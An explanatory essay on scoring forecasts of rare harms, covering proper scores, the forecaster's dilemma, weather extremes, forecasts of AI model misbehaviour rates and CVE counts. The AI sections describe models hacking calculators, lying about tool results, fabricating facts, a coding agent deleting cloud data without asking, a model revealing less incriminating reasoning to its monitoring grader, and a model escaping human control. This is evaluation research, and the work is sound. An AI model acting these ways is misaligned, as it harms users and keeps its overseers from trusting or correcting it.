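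### When the harm almost never happens

Suppose the true rate of some harm is 0.1%. A forecaster who always says 0.1% has an expected Brier score of 0.000999, and one who always says zero has an expected score of 0.001000. A paired test would need about 31,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. But a single occurrence of the harm would prove the zero forecast wrong, and there is an 80% chance of seeing at least one within about 1,600 cases. The logarithmic score reflects this by giving an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the harm occurs.

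When a forecast is wrong but not zero, the logarithmic score has less of an advantage over the Brier score than it appears to. If the true rate is 0.1% and an assessor says 0.01%, the expected Brier score is 0.08% worse than that of the correct forecast, while the expected logarithmic score is 18% worse. But the logarithmic score also varies more from case to case, so detecting the error would still take about 21,000 cases, compared with 39,000 for the Brier score. With either score, the scorer has to wait for roughly 20 to 40 harms, because cases without harm provide little information.

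Pooling rare and common events can hide excellent skill at forecasting the rare ones as easily as poor skill. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 overall, which looks better because lower scores are better.

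When a harm has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is the *rule of three*. It holds because a harm with true rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n cases, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. With no harm in 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million cases without harm. Clustering raises this limit. If the 300 cases were ten rewordings each of 30 prompts, and the rewordings always gave the same result, there would be only 30 independent cases and the limit would be about 10%.

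Meteorologists have designed special scores for rare yes-or-no warnings. As Lerch and colleagues note, the standard measures shrink towards trivial values as events become rarer, a problem that Ferro and Stephenson addressed in 2011. One of the measures they proposed is the *extremal dependence index*:

**(ln F − ln H) ÷ (ln F + ln H)**

The extremal dependence index is calculated from H, the share of events that the forecaster flagged, and F, the share of non-events flagged. Random warnings score 0 and the maximum is 1. Suppose one forecaster flags 10% of harms and 1% of harmless cases, and another, working on a much rarer harm, flags 1% of harms and 0.01% of harmless cases. Peirce's measure, H − F, is 9 percentage points for the first and about 1 for the second, but the index is 0.33 for both.

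That stability has drawbacks. A reader cannot tell from an index of 0.33 that the second forecaster misses 99% of the harms. The index also does not measure what share of alarms are false. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.72, and would score the same if tornadoes had been ten times rarer and he had flagged the same shares of tornado and non-tornado cases. Fewer than 4% of his alarms would then have come true, compared with the actual 28%. The index does not measure calibration either, and it cannot be calculated if the forecaster has no hits or no false alarms, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It can help to compare warning systems, but Murphy's advice to keep the whole table still applies.

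### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for good forecasters by asking who predicted it. This rewards anyone who always predicts disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 model releases lead to a serious incident. One assessor puts the risk of one at 90% for every release, and another puts it at 1%. On the 10 releases with incidents, the first assessor has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.98. On all 1,000, their scores are 0.80 and 0.0099.

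The same reversal can discredit the best possible forecaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes that were one-third predictable and two-thirds random. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, and an "extremist" always added a large constant to that forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

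Extreme outcomes usually combine a high predictable part with unforeseeable bad luck. In this simulation, when the outcome was 3, the ideal forecast averaged only 1. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, extreme events will therefore appear to have been underestimated even when the forecasts were calibrated. An investigation that looks only at AI incidents will tend to find that assessors underrated them, even if the assessors made no mistake.

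The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US inflation. When the researchers scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast a year ahead better than they forecast the current quarter. For the best model, this pattern disappeared when the researchers scored every quarter.

Scorers can safely group cases by the forecast, as a reliability diagram does, because the forecaster fixed it before the outcome. To put more emphasis on extremes, they can use a *weighted score* that still counts every case. For quantities, the weighted version of the CRPS is

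**∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt**

where the weight w depends on the threshold t and not on the outcome y. Suppose a developer cares only about quarters with more than 25 incidents, and sets w to 1 above 25 and 0 below. One assessor gives equal chances to 10, 20 and 30 incidents every quarter, and an alarmist always says 40.

| Incidents | Assessor's weighted score | Alarmist's weighted score |
|---|---|---|
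| 22 | 0.56 | 15 |
| 35 | 7.22 | 5 |

The alarmist scores better in the bad quarter, but false alarms sharply lower the alarmist's score in the quiet one. For yes-or-no forecasts, the scorer can give extra weight to every question about a severe harm, whether or not the harm occurred.

Weighting a score towards extreme events does not add evidence about them. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests with weighted scores were often no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests with ordinary scores. When few or no outcomes exceed the threshold, the weighted score favours the forecaster who gave extreme events the lower probability. An assessor who complacently gives AI catastrophes a low probability could therefore earn an excellent weighted score until one occurs.

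*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved that proper scores can fail to detect arbitrarily large errors about the tail, meaning the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecast of damages is correct except that it gives a tiny weight to a second distribution with far larger losses. Its probabilities for the largest losses may be wrong by a factor of thousands, but its expected score barely changes, and the smaller the weight, the smaller the change. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) showed that using several scores together does not solve the problem.

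Allen and colleagues propose testing forecasts of extreme losses directly. The scorer checks whether losses exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied, and whether the losses above it are as large as implied. Both checks require some losses above the threshold.

### Does skill at small events carry over to large ones?

No statistic can show whether someone was skilled at forecasting a single unprecedented catastrophe. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to reject the 1% estimate. A catastrophe would favour the first assessor over the second by 100 to 1, but it would give even more support to someone who had said 90% every year. This evidence would also come too late to be useful.

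The usual reply is that assessors can show their skill on smaller, more frequent events, including precursors of the harm, and that this skill will carry over to the rare harm. Weather forecasting is a good test of this because AI models trained on past weather now compete with physics-based models, and weather records are broken somewhere every day.

In the first large comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that most of the AI models they tested beat a leading physics-based model on average. But the physics-based model was better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Scoring only cases where a record was broken can favor models that predict extremes too often, a problem known as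 the forecaster's dilemma. They therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the results were consistent.

Six months later, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about heat. Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because its AI models had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which mutes extremes, while the physics-based model gave one possible outcome. They compared probability forecasts instead, using all cases and thresholds fixed in advance. For forecasts three days ahead, the best AI model had a Brier skill score of +0.23 against the physics-based forecasts for the hottest tenth of conditions, and nearly the same score, +0.24, for record heat.

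That result covers one year and one variable, and it depends on which data are used as the outcome. This choice can change the ranking of models on extreme events even when it hardly matters for ordinary ones. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, but only 317,000 appear in both. The AI models were clearly better when scored against the second reconstruction, but the results against the first were mixed, and the physics-based model was better at some lead times. The AI models were also better when scored against measurements from weather stations.

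Skill can also carry over only in part. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the same AI model predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate their peak winds. An assessor of AI might likewise be good at predicting which models will cause trouble but poor at predicting how much.

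The closest parallel to forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe is an experiment described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). Researchers trained an AI weather model on data without the strongest cyclones, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms. But Zhang and colleagues mention that an AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. Weather that sets a local record has often occurred elsewhere. If that explains the difference, skill carries over to large events when the forecaster has seen similar ones, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

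Transfer is more plausible when the large event is the same behaviour on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual queries are to produce a harmful response, then extrapolates from a small evaluation to the much larger number of queries after release. This method assumes that the evaluation includes the most dangerous kinds of query and that future users will ask similar things. Those assumptions are plausible for a model that occasionally gives dangerous instructions, but much less so for one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to escape human control, because its minor errors and its escape would have different causes.

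An assessor can test part of the claim by reporting skill separately for minor, moderate and serious incidents. If the assessor shows skill on minor incidents but not on moderate ones, there is little reason to trust their assessments of catastrophes. If the skill persists through serious incidents, that supports trusting the assessor on somewhat worse incidents with similar causes, but the record still wouldn't cover a catastrophe with a new cause.

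## Testing predicted rates of model misbehaviour

Minor misbehaviour is common enough that a developer can score forecasts of it within weeks of a release. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study of June 2026, the source of the calculator-hacking forecast, has much of what other AI risk assessments lack. Its researchers made numerical predictions, fixed them before seeing the outcomes, and registered a test against each of two baselines. The study's method narrowly beat the more elaborate baseline but did not beat the simpler one.

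### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues had the unreleased model reply to a random sample of messages from earlier ChatGPT conversations. A language-model grader then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The share of replies it flagged became the forecast, and after release the same grader checked real conversations.

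The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the only model whose outcomes the researchers had not seen when they finalized their forecasts. They excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

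One reason to replay real conversations is that models can often recognise a test and may behave better during it. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

### The registered tests

The simpler baseline, persistence, predicted that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the rates observed for GPT-5.2, its predecessor in the study. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already relies on in its safety reports. Failure rates are far higher on such prompts than in ordinary use, so for each category the researchers fitted a line relating test results to real rates for three earlier models, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. They could do this for only nine categories,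 all of disallowed content.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model.

Both tests used the logarithmic score, averaged over categories. If two methods are equally good, each category's difference in score is as likely to favour one as the other. The test reverses the signs of these differences in every combination and counts how often the resulting average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average. Nine categories give 512 combinations, so a p-value of 0.0469 means that 24 of them met this condition.

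| Forecasts | Against previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.6567 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.0469 |

Both corrections came after the researchers had seen the outcomes, and each made a baseline stronger. One fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other fixed a typo that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against treating the final win over Challenging Prompts as confirmatory. The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either baseline.

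The comparison with the previous rate is also fragile, because the score gives most weight to common misbehaviours and a few of them dominate the total. The simulation did much worse than the previous rate on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, the simulation's average score would have been better than the previous rate's. The test is too weak to show that the simulation adds nothing, but it provides no evidence that the simulation predicts better than the previous rate.

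The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. This is weak evidence of skill because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with observed rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that reuse the previous rate.

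### Categories that changed

OpenAI argues that the most important categories to predict are those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Across three releases, 13 such changes occurred in the categories that Challenging Prompts cover. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12, and Challenging Prompts 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, 11 of the 20 categories changed this much, and in 8 of them the simulation's prediction was closer than the previous rate to the rate after release.

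The argument has some force. A developer already knows how the old model behaves and mainly needs to learn what has got worse, and a forecast that repeats the old model's rate can never predict an increase.

Nobody knows before the release which categories will change. A category enters the subset only if the previous rate proves wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, so the comparison leaves out every case in which that baseline did well. This is a form of the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who doubled or halved each old rate on a coin toss would beat the previous rate about half the time among categories whose rates doubled, and never among those whose rates stayed the same. The simulation beat the previous rate in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

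A fairer comparison uses the categories where the simulation *predicted* a large change, because a developer can identify those before release. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to the outcome in four of these, and the previous rate was closer in the other four.

The simulation did better at predicting direction, for which the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. The published rates for nine categories and three releases give a table like Finley's, where a "large" change is again a factor of at least 1.5:

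| | Large change | No large change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted a large change | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Simulation predicted no large change | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 27 |

Seven of the 12 warnings coincided with large changes, and all seven predicted the direction correctly. Twelve random warnings would have coincided with about six large changes and predicted the wrong direction for about half of them. Including small changes, the direction was right for 10 of the 12 warnings. A developer could therefore have put some trust in the predicted direction, but would have missed almost half of the large changes.

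Challenging Prompts were a weak baseline for predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Three of their six wrong predictions were for extremist content, where no model failed any of the test prompts and the researchers counted the resulting ties as wrong. Always predicting a rise would have been right 8 times out of 13. Predicting that each rate would reverse its last change would have been right for 7 of the 8 large changes at the last two releases, as many as the simulation. Such a rule is easy to find once the outcomes are known, so this result is weak evidence for it, but the rule would make a good baseline to register before future releases.

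### Why the simulation lost to the previous rate

Williams and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours persistence, the baseline that predicts no change. They add that the simulation had a fixed bias, which hurt its accuracy most where rates had changed little. For harassment, it predicted 36.5 flagged replies per 100,000, while the observed rate rose from 56.0 for GPT-5.2 to 63.4 for GPT-5.4.

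The simulation's worst error was for calculator hacking, where it predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Using the previous rate of 11.0 as the prediction would also have given too low a figure, but only by a factor of about three. Someone who trusted the simulation would have expected the rate to fall sharply, but it roughly tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. This removed any difference between old and new users' requests, so the remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies through different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this.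 Replies can also depend on web pages, files and other tools that change over time, which is a harder problem.

Even a perfect simulation would have limited accuracy, because misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This was partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models after release. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations. More recent data might also have made the baseline even harder to beat, since it used GPT-5.2's rates from December and January to predict GPT-5.4's rates in March.

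### Would a blend do better?

An average of the simulation and the previous rate might still beat both. The published rates allow a rough check. For a forecast p and an observed rate q, both small, the logarithmic score is worse than that of a perfect forecast by about

**q ln(q ÷ p) − q + p**

For calculator hacking, with rates per 100,000, this excess is 73 for the simulation and 17 for the previous rate. Adding it up over the nine categories with published figures for all three releases gives the following totals, where lower is better:

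| Model forecast | Previous rate | Simulation | Average of the two | Previous rate × simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 21 | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 60 | 29 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 10 |

Over the three releases, the average of the two forecasts has about a fifth less excess error than either forecast alone. It was also the best of the four methods on the first two releases, so a developer could have chosen it before GPT-5.4, where it beat both forecasts.

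The evidence for averaging is much weaker when all 20 of GPT-5.4's categories count. The average still has the lowest error, at 123, against 171 for the previous rate and 235 for the simulation. But its whole advantage over the previous rate comes from one category, lying about tools, where the actual rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 198. Without that category, the previous rate has an error of 73 and the average 105. In 16 of the 20 categories, the previous rate and the simulation were both too high or both too low, so averaging them could not cancel their errors.

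The forecasts in the last column of the table are meant to remove the simulation's bias instead. If the simulation understates every model's rate by the same factor, dividing the new model's simulated rate by the old one's cancels the error. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, a factor of 1.76. Multiplying the real previous rate of 17.9 by 1.76 gives about 31, which is closer to the outcome of 39 than either original forecast. This method did best on GPT-5.4 but poorly on GPT-5.2, because the simulation predicted that sexual content and help with violent crime would fall, when both rose.

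To test a blend properly, a developer would choose its weights using past releases, then register the blend and both of its components before the next release. Each release should count as one piece of evidence, since all its categories share one model and one simulator. If the blend were no better than the previous rate, it would beat it on five releases in a row only about 3% of the time.

### Forecasts from public conversations

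Outside evaluators cannot repeat the study with OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

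*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but it may be enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand replies from one that happens once in a million. WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the conversations predated it.

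Predictions from the public data were least accurate for six categories of misbehaviour linked to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. These categories include fabricated facts and false claims of finished work, and their prediction errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which an agent might go wrong.

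Sheahan and Carroll also withheld the models' private reasoning from the grader, because outsiders rarely have access to it. The average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The natural baseline for an outsider is the last rate the developer published. Even if a forecast from WildChat cannot beat that rate, it would still be useful for developers who publish nothing.

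### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but has had trouble scoring them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in April, predicted, for example, that 0.056% of replies would break the harassment policy. It also warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulation had changed too much for anyone to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the grader and sampling method used for each forecast until it has scored that forecast.

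For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared simulations with other simulations to reduce bias. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and that unsafe replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. These were the changes in disallowed content that were significant at the 10% level. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would pass the test by chance.

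In the nearest thing to a later success, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent for OpenAI's own staff, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use found increases "of similar magnitude". But some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a near-final version of the same model, so the prediction and the check were not fully independent.

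In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) predicted about 53% fewer misbehaviour flags than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader looks for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the predicted fall could therefore be misbehaviour that the grader now misses. Scoring the forecast with the same grader after release would not expose this problem, because the predicted and observed counts would both be too low. It would be better to have people check a sample of cases using evidence other than the model's reasoning.

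### Failures too rare for the simulation

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate above about 1 in 35,000 replies. Their audit of real conversations found none. The value of that result depends on how well the audit can detect new behaviours. The researchers assumed it would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 samples. Their main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it.

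A simulation is likely to miss much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate to account for this. This would help only if the old conversations include the kind of situation that triggers the failure.

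The alternative is to extrapolate from a small evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* does this, and argues that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation than the forecasts its authors could check. But no developer can test billions of queries before release, so the longest extrapolations are the hardest to verify. The paper suggests updating forecasts as real queries arrive. A developer could score these forecasts by predicting the number of failures in the first million conversations, then in the first ten million, and comparing each actual count with the prediction and with the number expected from the previous model's rate.

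## Testing forecasts of software vulnerabilities

Forecasts about software flaws are easier to score than most forecasts about AI, because thousands of new flaws enter the public CVE catalogue every month and anyone can count them. They now also test how well people anticipate the effects of AI. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the flood of new flaws in 2026 to AI-assisted searching (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026).

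### The yearly total

In February, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026 (90% interval 30,012 to 117,673). In June it projected about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The catalogue passed that figure in mid-September, and VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries on 13 November. In Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), published on 4 December, Todd Schell of the software company Ivanti put the year's count 114% above the 2025 total. That implies about 103,000 CVEs if the 2025 total was 48,150, the figure Cornelißen takes from the tracking site CVE.ICU.

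The count is therefore still inside FIRST's interval. The catalogue would need about 14,600 more entries by 31 December, or 540 a day, to exceed its upper bound. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) gives totals that average about 500 a day in September and 560 a day for most of October. The pace seems to have slowed since mid-November, so the year will probably end inside the interval but near the top.

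The median did much worse. It can be compared with three simple rules, all available in February. The first repeats the 2025 total. The second repeats the growth from 2024 to 2025, starting from the 40,704 CVEs that DefectDojo's source recorded in 2024. The third uses the average growth since 2021, about 24% a year, calculated from the half-yearly counts on Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks the exploitation of software flaws.

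| Forecast for 2026 | CVEs | Shortfall so far | FIRST's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total as 2025 | 48,150 | 54,900 | +0.21 |
| Last year's growth repeated | 57,000 | 46,000 | +0.05 |
| Average growth since 2021 | 60,000 | 43,000 | −0.01 |
| FIRST's median | 59,427 | 43,600 | |

FIRST clearly beat a forecast of no change, but extending past growth would have worked about as well. All four forecasts were more than 40% too low. These results cover only one year, and in a year like this any forecaster who guessed higher would have scored better.

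FIRST's yearly forecast for 2025 provides some evidence of skill. Its error was 7.48%, according to a FIRST press release reprinted in DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026), whereas repeating the 2024 total would have missed by at least 15%. But Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, described the 2026 method as new, so the 2025 result may not indicate how accurate the 2026 forecast will be.

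The outcome rule matters even for a simple count, because sources report different totals. FIRST's total for 2025 was 49,972, about 1,800 more than CVE.ICU's. For January 2026, Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), while Jerry Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, counted 4,283 from the CVE records. A scorer could substantially change the apparent size of an error by switching sources after the fact.

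The count also depends on how fast people catalogue flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip in the count often means staff were ill or on holiday. A forecaster who understands software security very well could still get the total wrong because one organisation cleared its backlog.

### The monthly forecasts

Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) compared the February forecast with actual counts for the first four months of 2026. The last column below adds a naive baseline of 4,015 CVEs every month. This is the monthly average for 2025 if that year's total was 48,185, as Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports.

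| Month | FIRST's forecast | Actual count | FIRST's error | Error of a flat 4,015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | 4,283 | 945 | 268 |
| February | 3,320 | 4,420 | 1,100 | 405 |
| March | 3,651 | 5,930 | 2,279 | 1,915 |
| April | 3,564 | 5,660 | 2,096 | 1,645 |
| Total | 13,873 | 20,293 | 6,420 | 4,233 |

The flat rule was closer every month, and FIRST's skill score against it is 1 − 6,420 ÷ 4,233, or −0.52. Even this score overstates the forecast's skill, because FIRST published the forecast on 11 February, after January had ended. Taking January's count that day and repeating it for February to April would have given a total error of 3,161, compared with FIRST's 5,475.

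The monthly forecasts for the year add up to 43,757, which is 26% below the median of 59,427 that FIRST announced and 9% below the 2025 total. Gamblin treats 43,757 as FIRST's forecast for the year and does not mention 59,427. FIRST had two central forecasts for the same quantity, and a reader can't tell which one it believed. The most likely explanation is that the figures come from different models. The press release describes a new model for the yearly figure, built to show the range of possible outcomes as well as predict a single number accurately. Gamblin says the model behind the monthly forecasts learned from publication patterns in 2024 and 2025.

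The difference also affects how large the forecast's error appears. Reports in June that CVEs were running 46% "above forecast" used the monthly figures, but the new projection of 66,000 was only 11% above the announced median.

Gamblin attributes most of the overshoot to two organisations that assign CVE numbers. GitHub's security advisory team issued 4,313 in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by numbering old advisories. VulnCheck issued 837, up from 26. These increases don't explain the whole error, because the model had predicted a fall from the 2025 average. If 2026 had matched that average, the count would still have exceeded the monthly forecasts by about 2,200, a third of the actual excess.

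In May, Gamblin fitted a new model to the data through April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year. Repeating April's count for the remaining eight months gives a total of 65,573, so the model's forecast was almost identical to a persistence forecast. The model predicted 5,736 CVEs for September, but DefectDojo reports an actual count of 15,074.

Gamblin warned that the projection assumed current publication practices would continue. He expected GitHub's growth to level off, and put AI-discovered flaws at under 1% of the total, but thought they could become significant later in the year. DefectDojo lists cheaper bug-finding first among the causes of the later surge. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws, and similar models became commercially available in June. Few of the extra flaws trace back to Anthropic itself, which VulnCheck credited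 with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

A trend baseline would have come far closer than 66,000. March and April together had 2,887 more CVEs than January and February, and adding the same increase every two months gives about 95,500 for the year. But nobody registered that rule in advance, and because April's count was lower than March's, another forecaster could have concluded from the same data that growth had stopped.

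### Is a very wide interval a sign of skill?

FIRST's 90% interval has so far contained a result that every simple growth rule missed badly. The forecast deserves some credit for that, but the interval is so wide that it is hard to judge how much.

The interval is symmetric on a multiplicative scale, since the median is 1.98 times the lower end and the upper end is 1.98 times the median. Leverett described it to Computer Weekly as asymmetric because the total was more likely to rise than fall. If the forecast followed a bell curve on the multiplicative scale, the forecast probability that 2026 would have fewer CVEs than 2025 was 31%, and the probability of fewer than 50,000 was 34%. Yet FIRST said without qualification in its press release that 2026 would be the first year to exceed 50,000.

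Much of the lower half was also implausible on the day of publication. January's count was already 4,283, so the year could have ended below 30,012 only if the monthly rate had then fallen to about 42% below the 2025 average.

The probability in the upper tail is also unclear. A 90% interval with equal tails leaves a 5% chance of a result above its upper end, but in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Leverett gave a 10% chance of exceeding 118,000. FIRST could remove the ambiguity by stating the probability of a result below each end of the interval.

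A scorer can check whether the width was worthwhile by comparing it with an interval based on past growth. Yearly growth since 2021 has ranged from about 16% to 38%. A standard 90% prediction interval fitted to those four growth rates is about 49,000 to 73,000, with a median of 60,000. The table shows the quantile loss for the three stated values of each forecast, where lower is better.

| Forecast | 90% interval | Score if the total is 60,000 | Score if the total is 103,000 |
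|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 30,012 to 117,673 | 3,100 | 17,400 |
| Past growth | 49,000 to 73,000 | 800 | 35,100 |

FIRST's wide interval would have scored about four times worse than the narrow one in an ordinary year, but it scores twice as well in a year as extreme as 2026. If every year were one of these two kinds, the wide interval would score better on average as long as extreme years came more than about once in nine years. This comparison doesn't establish whether FIRST had good reason to expect them that often. Leverett said that most of the width was "just statistics", but that discussion of emerging technologies had made the team more comfortable publishing it.

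The upper end of FIRST's previous forecast, for 2025, was 50,000 vulnerabilities, and FIRST counted 28 fewer than that. Two results in a row near the top of the range suggest that the forecasts run low, though two is a very small sample and the method changed between them. Publishing an interval for each month would build a record faster, provided the scorer accounted for the dependence between months.

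Wide prediction intervals can also reveal that a model has little information to work with. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to forecast how often people would mention or attack individual software flaws, many of which had only 10 to 30 days of data. A standard time-series model that usually needs 50 to 100 observations gave intervals that often spanned many orders of magnitude, and it sometimes predicted negative counts. For such short records, they recommend starting with a rolling average or a simple decay curve, which they found more reliable. They show this mainly with charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to tell.

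### What EPSS predicts

A security team facing 100,000 new flaws needs to know which ones attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes daily estimates of each flaw's chance of observed exploitation within 30 days.

The SANS Internet Storm Center describes EPSS as a gradient-boosted model with about 1,400 inputs. It combines many small decision trees, each new one added to correct the errors of those before it. The inputs include published exploit code, threat-intelligence feeds and catalogue details about the flaw. The model learns from past cases which combinations of inputs tended to come before observed attacks.

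Empirical Security (2026), the company that trains the model, released version 5 in May. The new version has a better classifier for recognising published exploit code, extra data feeds, a different optimisation method and a revised calibration step. On data from 4 May, its ranking score was 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

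Empirical Security calls this a 23% improvement. Version 5 also closed about a quarter of the gap between version 4 and a perfect score. The gains are large if they hold on later data, but Empirical Security does not say in its announcement whether version 5 was trained on any of the outcomes used in the test. A fair test would freeze both versions and compare their forecasts for the following month.

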